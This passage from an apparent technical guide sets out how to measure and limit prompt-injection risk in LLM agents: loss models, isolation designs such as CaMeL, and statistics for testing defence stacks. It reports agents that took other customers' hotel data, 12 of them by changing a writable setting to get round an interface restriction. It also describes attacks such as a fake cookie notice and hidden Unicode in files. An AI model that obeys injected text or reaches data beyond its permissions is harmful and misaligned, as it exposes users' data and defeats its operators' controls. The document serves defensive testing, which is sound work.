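Suppose the email assistant can read a company's whole archive, and a leak would cost $1 million. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, the expected loss per attempt is $2,000. If the company restricts the assistant to recent mail, so that a leak would cost $100,000, a success rate of 2% gives the same expected loss. Two independent detectors would then each need to catch only 68% of injections instead of 90%.

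If every successful attempt causes a new loss, the two designs still have equal expected losses, at $200,000 each over 100 attempts. If only the first leak causes damage, the expected loss is the chance of at least one leak multiplied by the damage. Over 100 attempts, that is 86.7% × $100,000 = $86,700 for the restricted assistant and 18.1% × $1 million = $181,000 for the other design. The restricted assistant is then the better choice, even though it is more likely to leak something.

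Reducing the worst loss tenfold reduces L tenfold only if every successful attack causes the worst loss. Suppose 99% of successful attacks cost $10,000 and 1% cost $1 million, for an average of $19,900. Lowering the maximum to $100,000 reduces the average only to $10,900. An attacker who can choose what to steal may cause the worst loss every time, so the operator should check both the average loss and the worst loss.

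The calculation also requires harms that can be compared on one scale. A company that couldn't survive a $1 million loss shouldn't treat it as equivalent to ten losses of $100,000. There is also no agreed way to weigh a leaked medical record against a deleted file.

Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation shows both the value and the weakness of such a scale. Compared with no defence, task-bound permissions reduced the compromised model's success rate about fourfold and its average harm more than fourteenfold. Harm fell further because only low-severity actions remained. But the severity score depends on the tool and not on the content, so writing a file always scores 3, even if the file contains a false pressure reading that could lead to an accident.

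### Separating reading from acting

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) aims to limit the worst outcomes by giving an unsupervised agent no more than two of three abilities in one session: reading untrusted input, accessing sensitive data or systems, and changing things or communicating externally. The email assistant has all three. The company could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from confidential data, or restrict whom it can write to. Each option removes something staff might want. Meta warns that the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

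*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six ways to apply this principle.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
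| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Influence the choice, if it is in the user's request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the content that those calls handle |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer for its own document wrong |
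| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Change the values that the reader extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and isolated readers | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's text before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the removal |

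For example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss's address. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a second email or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message the boss receives.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also controls how data moves through the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts. A privileged model reads only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A quarantined model without tools extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, labels every value, and checks the labels against security policies before each tool call.

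Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a colleague the report she requested in her last email. The program might find that email, extract the report's name, take her address from the contact list and send the file. An injection in the email could change the name of the report, but it couldn't add a step. The labels would show that the name came from an email, so a policy could stop the assistant from sending a confidential file chosen that way.

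This separation makes the system somewhat less capable. Aljumaily and colleagues cite a result in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Planning in advance can also fail outright. *SPA* (2026) describes a design that plans with imagined tools before it checks the real ones, and can't continue if none match.

The performance loss is greater when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because it normally looks at the screen before each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write the whole plan first, with branches for whatever might appear. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches in AgentDojo. Their system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

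An attacker could still steer the agent down a harmful branch of its own plan. In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because the plan allowed it to dismiss cookie notices. The click opened a hostile site. Foerster and colleagues note that policies for such actions are hard to write because the same click could close a window or delete a file.

### Isolating customers from each other

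An assistant that serves many customers can expose all of them if it chooses whose data to request. Baig, Gillani and colleagues tested this with hotel data in *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026). The agent's user had access to three hotels but was working on one. In one version, the agent named a hotel in each request, and the server checked that the user was entitled to that hotel's data. When an ordinary-sounding message asked for a comparison with another hotel, agents requested the other hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server supplied it every time.

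Baig and colleagues then removed the hotel from the request, so the agent could not name another one. In 56 trials with the same message, no request for another hotel passed through the interface. However, 12 agents got the data by changing a writable setting outside the interface that determined which hotel they were working on. The interface restriction therefore works only if the agent can't change the permissions behind it. The company's deployed system protects the setting with a cryptographic signature.

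A standing instruction not to retrieve another hotel's data also had no failures in 33 trials, but a true failure rate of up to 10% would be consistent with that result. More trials would narrow that range but could not rule out a failure on the next attempt, whereas a request that the interface cannot express never succeeds.

Isolating customer accounts greatly reduces expected loss. If a vendor serves 1,000 companies through one shared credential, one successful injection could expose all of them. To keep the expected number of exposed companies the same as with isolated accounts, the success rate per attempt would have to be 1,000 times lower, or 0.0002% instead of 0.2%.

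### Chains of agents

In a multi-agent system, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a compromise can spread without a new message from the attacker. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* tested six agents that analysed financial documents. In its opening example, an injection makes the compliance agent issue a false approval, which the coordinating agent passes on without rechecking it.

Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and signing the messages reduced this to 2.8%. The 4.2% average reported for all the defences together may be slightly too high, because the rates for the four kinds of attack imply 3.2%. The tests used older models, including GPT-4o, and a fixed set of attacks.

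The spread depends on the success rate and the number of contacts. If a compromised agent sends one message to each of b others, and each message compromises its recipient with probability t, it compromises b × t agents on average. The attack can keep spreading if this average is above 1. With five contacts, the average is 1.55 at a success rate of 31% and 0.14 at 2.8%. But agents may exchange many messages. If each of the five contacts receives ten messages, and these succeed independently at 2.8%, its chance of being compromised is 25% and the average rises to 1.2.

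A longer chain can also weaken an attack. *Mind Viruses* (2026) found that ideas spread less between agents when they had to pass through more intermediate agents. Restricting communication can impair collaboration, though. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which defences that reduced the spread had this effect. The operator also may not control the whole chain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a compromise can come from another organisation's agent, through channels that the operator can neither inspect nor change.

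### Gaps in the rules

A fixed rule can have errors, and repeated attempts help an attacker find them. Aljumaily and colleagues ran 33 effective attack variants through the code of each monitor. The simple argument checks would have allowed 18, the hardened version six and the task-bound permissions one. In simulation, an attacker who kept changing details such as the recipient or file path succeeded within 25 attempts 84.6% of the time against the simple checks and 30.8% against the hardened ones. The real models did about equally well against both versions because the static attacks didn't include such variations. Once an attacker finds a gap, the same action will pass every time until someone repairs the code.

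Operators may also leave rules out. When the researchers' simulation included each rule with 80% probability, the compromised model's average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62. At 60%, it rose to 3.21.

Complete rules take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which confines an agent's tools to a restricted environment, as safe but demanding because someone has to configure each new capability. Users may loosen the rules to avoid that work. As of June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let shell commands run without approval. Some of those rules allowed any command, and others allowed general-purpose programming languages, which Anthropic considers equivalent in practice. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it runs, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

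## Testing whether a stack meets its target

The email assistant's risk stays within 1% over 100 attempts only if at most one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. A few hundred test attacks aren't enough to show that a stack meets this target, because a stack that lets through one attack in 1,000 would probably stop all of them too.

### The number of attempts needed

Suppose testers make N independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

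(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one test in 20 would end without a success. Showing that p is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 attempts without a success, and showing that a stack meets a 1% target over 1,000 attempts would take about 300,000. The 6,000 failed attempts in the public email-assistant challenge give a bound of 0.05%, which is five times the 0.01% that the company's target requires.

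A single success raises the bound to about 4.7/N, so the testers would need 47,000 attempts instead of 30,000. With two successes they would need 63,000. Before they start, they should decide how many attempts to run and how many successes to allow. If they keep adding attempts until the result looks good enough, an inadequate stack gets several chances to pass.

A stack that only just meets the target will usually fail the test. If the true rate is exactly 0.01%, the chance of seeing no successful attacks in 30,000 attempts is 5%. The chance rises to 22% if the true rate is half the target, and to 74% if it is a tenth. To have a good chance of passing, the operator therefore needs either a stack about ten times better than the target or a much longer test.

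Testing the two detectors separately takes far fewer attacks, but it is only valid if they miss attacks independently. In that case, each has to catch 97.8% of injections, and about 130 attacks without a miss would be enough to show that for each one. In the jailbreak study by Alotaibi and colleagues, even estimates that allowed for shared misses were too low for several assembled stacks.

A lockout reduces the number of attempts needed for testing. If the assistant cuts off a sender at the first detection, the company needs to know how often a sender succeeds before losing access. About 300 test senders without a success would show that fewer than 1% of senders succeed. Each sender gets only 1.09 attempts on average, so the whole test takes about 330 attempts.

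### Browser tests with and without safeguards

In its July 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports a test of browser agents on 129 scenarios. The models ran inside Claude Cowork, one of the company's agent products, and read pages or screenshots containing attacks by professional red-teamers. The attacker had ten attempts per scenario, or 1,290 in total, and a program checked whether each injection had worked. Auto mode paired its action classifier with Anthropic's injection probes. The results below are with extended thinking.

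| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5's 3.70% is the share of attempts that succeeded, about 48 of 1,290, and all of those successes came from 11 of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* compares the 3.7% with a rate of zero across 129 scenarios, which mixes attempts with scenarios. Measured by scenario, auto mode reduced the rate from 8.5% to zero.

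Zero of 129 scenarios is compatible with a true scenario rate of up to 2.3%, and Opus 4.8's one of 129 is compatible with up to 3.6%. The test therefore provides almost no evidence that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 once auto mode is on. It also can't distinguish Mythos 5 from Sonnet 5, although their rates without safeguards differ thirtyfold.

These bounds apply to ten attempts per scenario. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the bound per attempt would be 0.23%, and an attacker with that success rate would have a 21% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The result is therefore consistent both with a stack that meets the company's 1% target and with one that misses it by a factor of 20.

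The weaker models provide better evidence about the safeguards. About 406 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 without auto mode and one succeeded with it, a drop too large to be luck. A team can measure its own detectors the same way, by pairing them with a model that often obeys injections, so that more attacks reach the point where only a detector can stop them. It would still have to test the deployed model afterwards.

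Small differences between very low success rates mean much less. VentureBeat reports that in May 2026, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 with the safeguards then in place. The July figure is 0.08%. In 1,290 attempts, those rates would mean about six successes and about one, a difference that a single vulnerable scenario could explain.

An earlier browser test gives a clearer comparison between safeguards. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts per environment against Opus 4.5. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Each figure comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the gap between 8.0% and 7.6% could easily be chance. The fall to 1.4% is much too large to be chance, and three other models showed a similar improvement.

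Anthropic ran all of these tests itself, and it also built the scenarios, chose the safeguards and sells the product. It describes the browser test as adaptive, but the system card doesn't specify whether the red-teamers revised their attacks against auto mode itself. If they reused attacks developed against the model alone, the zero success rate is little evidence of how the stack would perform against an attacker who adapts to all of its layers. Anthropic also states that the probes and the classifier fail independently because the probes inspect incoming data and the classifier inspects outgoing actions. Independence is a reasonable design goal, but a test in which no attack succeeded can't confirm it.

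The figures may not apply to a customer's own system either. Cowork always runs with probes, so the 3.70% figure, which is for the model without probes, doesn't apply to its users. According to VentureBeat, customers who use the model through Anthropic's API don't get these safeguards. A company that built its email assistant that way would have to start from the figures without safeguards and test its own detectors.

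The next model, Opus 5.5, did well on prompt-injection tests, but Anthropic warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the problem as text that users paste in themselves. A browser test doesn't cover pasted text, and probes that inspect tool results may never receive it.

Results from different vendors are even harder to compare. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on its connectors, which link the model to outside services. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the failure rate is 3.7%, the same as Opus 5's browser figure, but the match is a coincidence because the two tests used different attacks, attackers and surfaces.

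### Why attempts are not all separate evidence

The 3/N rule assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts on the same scenario tend to have the same outcome. Without safeguards, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 118 scenarios, while over 40% of attempts succeeded in the other 11. Treating its 1,290 attempts as independent gives a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 4.7% around the 3.70% rate. Treating each scenario as one unit gives about 1.6% to 5.8%, assuming the successes were spread evenly over the 11 scenarios. An uneven spread would make the interval wider.

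Survey statisticians express the same loss as an effective sample size. With c attempts per scenario, and a correlation ρ between the outcomes of two attempts on the same scenario,

effective number of attempts = N / (1 + (c − 1)ρ)

For Opus 5 without safeguards, ρ is about 0.35, so the 1,290 attempts are equivalent to about 310 independent ones. With auto mode on, no attempts succeeded, so we can't estimate ρ from the data. If ρ were still 0.35, the upper bound on the success rate per attempt would be about 1%. Counting each scenario only once is the safest choice and gives an upper bound of 2.3%.

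The loss grows with the number of attempts per scenario. If testers attacked 300 scenarios 100 times each, a correlation of only 0.1 would reduce the effective number of attempts from 30,000 to about 2,750. This would raise the upper bound on p from 0.01% to 0.11%.

Attacks can also repeat across scenarios. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, that developers can use to collect injections for training a more resistant agent. Both tools attacked a small open-weights model, Qwen3-4B, on the same 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

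The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had seen in training. One method used fixed injections, and the other two rewrote theirs over about 250 attempts per task. Against the most successful method, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 47.5% of 40 tasks, and the other copy failed on 27.5%.

He and colleagues suspect that the larger collection contained mostly new wordings of a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete. The tools receive a reward for variety, but it measures differences in text. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could earn it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences.

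To test the explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each injection worked, then reduced the descriptions to a set of basic strategies. Another model rated, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained a separate set of attacks. If the tools had kept finding new strategies, the score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.2 on Qwen3-4B, while PISmith's stagnated or fell after about the first 50 training steps. A third tool, which the researchers rewarded for finding new strategies, reached about 0.6.

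The evidence is suggestive but thin. The 47.5% and 27.5% are 19 and 11 of the 40 tasks. If the two groups are treated as separate samples, a 95% interval for the difference is about −1 to 41 percentage points. The pattern held in three of four settings, but the differences in the other settings were one or two tasks each. As Help Net Security notes, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected model, and they haven't checked the strategy ratings against human judgement. They don't claim that repetition explains the whole gap.

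The study concerns training data, but repetition would cause the same problem in a test. If a stack blocks 7,000 versions of one trick, the testers have good evidence about that trick but very little about others. They should therefore report the number of distinct strategies and scenarios along with the number of attempts.

### A test procedure

Testers first need to define a scenario, an attempt and a success. For the email assistant, a scenario could combine one user request, one place for the injection and one harmful goal, such as forwarding a contract from an attachment. The definition of success can change the result more than the choice of defence does. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 14,560 tests on an open-source framework for building agents. The overall success rate was 5.3%, but injections that only had to change the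 agent's answer succeeded 35.7% of the time, while those that required a harmful action succeeded 2.5% of the time.

The scoring method needs the same care. In that study, a rule-based judge and a language-model judge scored the same runs. Their rates for complete success were close, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but the rule-based judge found partial compliance in 2.0% of runs and the language-model judge found it in 7.3%. Testers who choose the judge after seeing the results can therefore choose which rate to report.

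The number of attempts per scenario should match the number in the target. For a 1% risk over 100 attempts, testers can make 100 attempts at each of 300 different scenarios. If no scenario breaks, the upper bound on the share that break within 100 attempts is 3/300, or 1%, which is the company's target. The total is still 30,000 attempts, but only the scenarios have to be independent, not the attempts within each one. An attacker can also revise each attempt after the last one fails, because the result covers the whole series.

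The 300 scenarios give an average, so the stack can meet its target overall even if one entry point is weak. If the company wants the same assurance for attachments, message bodies and calendar invitations separately, it needs about 300 scenarios for each.

Testers should send attacks through the assembled stack in the same form as real content. Ying and colleagues tested injections written in invisible Unicode characters. None succeeded when they supplied the content as plain text, but 116 of 455 (25.5%) succeeded when they put it in files that the software had to open and extract.

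The test must also let the attacker adapt. Help Net Security reports that ready-made injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against the two small models that He and colleagues trained with their own method. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for around 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks. Even zero successes on 40 tasks would be compatible with a true success rate of 7%.

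During the test, the system should log each layer's verdict on the same input. In normal operation, nobody learns whether the email assistant's action check would have caught an attack that the classifier blocked. For a diagnostic run, testers can set the classifier to log its verdicts without blocking, and replace the tools that send mail and files with harmless stand-ins. Ying and colleagues used stand-ins that logged each call without carrying it out. Testers can then see from the logs which attacks both detectors miss. The headline figure must still come from a separate run with blocking switched on, because blocking changes what the attacker can learn.

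The report should give the success rate within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, each with an interval that treats scenarios as the units. A common way to calculate the interval is the bootstrap. Testers draw scenarios at random from their results, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original test, keeping all the attempts on each scenario together. They recalculate the rate for that sample, repeat the process several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates. If there were no successes in the original test, every redrawn sample also has none and the interval shrinks to zero, so they should use 3 divided by the number of scenarios as the upper limit instead.

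False alarms are much easier to measure, because the company has plenty of real mail. If the stack flags 20 of 10,000 harmless messages, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is about 0.12% to 0.31%. People have to check the flagged messages, since some may be real attacks.

Testers should also count how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, because an agent that stops working will resist most injections. When He and colleagues retrained a small Llama model to copy safe example responses, its worst attack success rate was between 15% and 20%, but the share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 40% to about 16%.

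The stack needs a new test after any change to the model or a detector, as Opus 5.5's trouble with pasted text shows. Testers should keep some scenarios hidden from the developers, who will otherwise fix the known cases and leave similar ones unfixed. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a stack passes by luck. A stack with a true rate of exactly 0.01% has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-attempt test once, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. The operator should therefore record failed tests as well as the final pass.

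### Extrapolating from small tests

Few operators can run 300,000 attempts, but they can run a smaller test and extrapolate the trend. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They studied harmful requests and other unwanted behaviour, not prompt injection, but the statistical problem is similar.

An ordinary test records only whether each query succeeded. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each query's probability of success, which can be small but above zero even if the query fails on the first try. They then look at the strongest queries. Let p(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, they found that it approximately follows

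−ln p(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln p(n) by the same factor. The researchers estimate the constants from the ten strongest queries in the test, because the average query reveals little about the rare ones that cause most of the risk.

Suppose the company's testers write 1,000 injections and run each one several hundred times. One in 100 works at least 1% of the time, and one in 1,000 works at least 5% of the time. If p is the success rate, −ln p falls from 4.61 to 3.00 over this tenfold step, which multiplies it by 0.65. If the next two tenfold steps do the same, −ln p falls to 1.95 and then 1.27. The testers would then expect one injection in 10,000 to work at least 14% of the time, and one in 100,000 at least 28% of the time. An attacker who could search through that many would probably find one that works often, even though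 no injection in the test came close to that success rate.

The forecast is sensitive to the few strongest injections. If the one-in-1,000 figure were 3% instead of 5%, the forecast for one in 100,000 would fall from 28% to 13%.

Jones and colleagues tested their method on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the probability that the strongest query among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit those instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries, were too low 72% of the time.

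They also forecast the chance of at least one success when each query runs once. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. The email assistant's success rate is 20 times too high for the company's target, so an error of that size could make a failing stack look adequate.

The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, that attackers don't adapt, and that the test is large enough for its ten strongest queries to show the shape of the extreme tail. The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue beyond that but haven't tested it.

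The formula is also harder to apply to a stack of detectors. In most of their experiments, the researchers could calculate the probability of a particular output directly from the model, so they could measure very small values. An operator would have to run each injection many times to estimate its success probability. A typical text classifier also gives the same verdict on the same text every time, so an injection that it flags has a success probability of exactly zero, however close its score was to the threshold. The formula can't use zeros, so it could forecast the strength of injections that get past the classifier, but not whether a new kind of injection will get past it.

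Curves fitted to repeated attempts on fixed scenarios have a similar weakness. For Opus 4.5, the beta-binomial and two-group models agree at 100 attempts but diverge beyond that, because they make different assumptions about scenarios where no attack has worked yet.

All these fits assume that the rarest successes follow the same pattern as the more common ones. That is plausible if the attacker keeps sampling from the same methods, but not if a different method succeeds in a new way. Hidden Unicode had a success rate of zero in the plain-text tests, so no curve fitted to them could have predicted its 25.5% success rate in files. A forecast above the target is therefore a good reason to reject a stack, but if the forecast is below the target, the operator still needs to test the stack with new attack methods.
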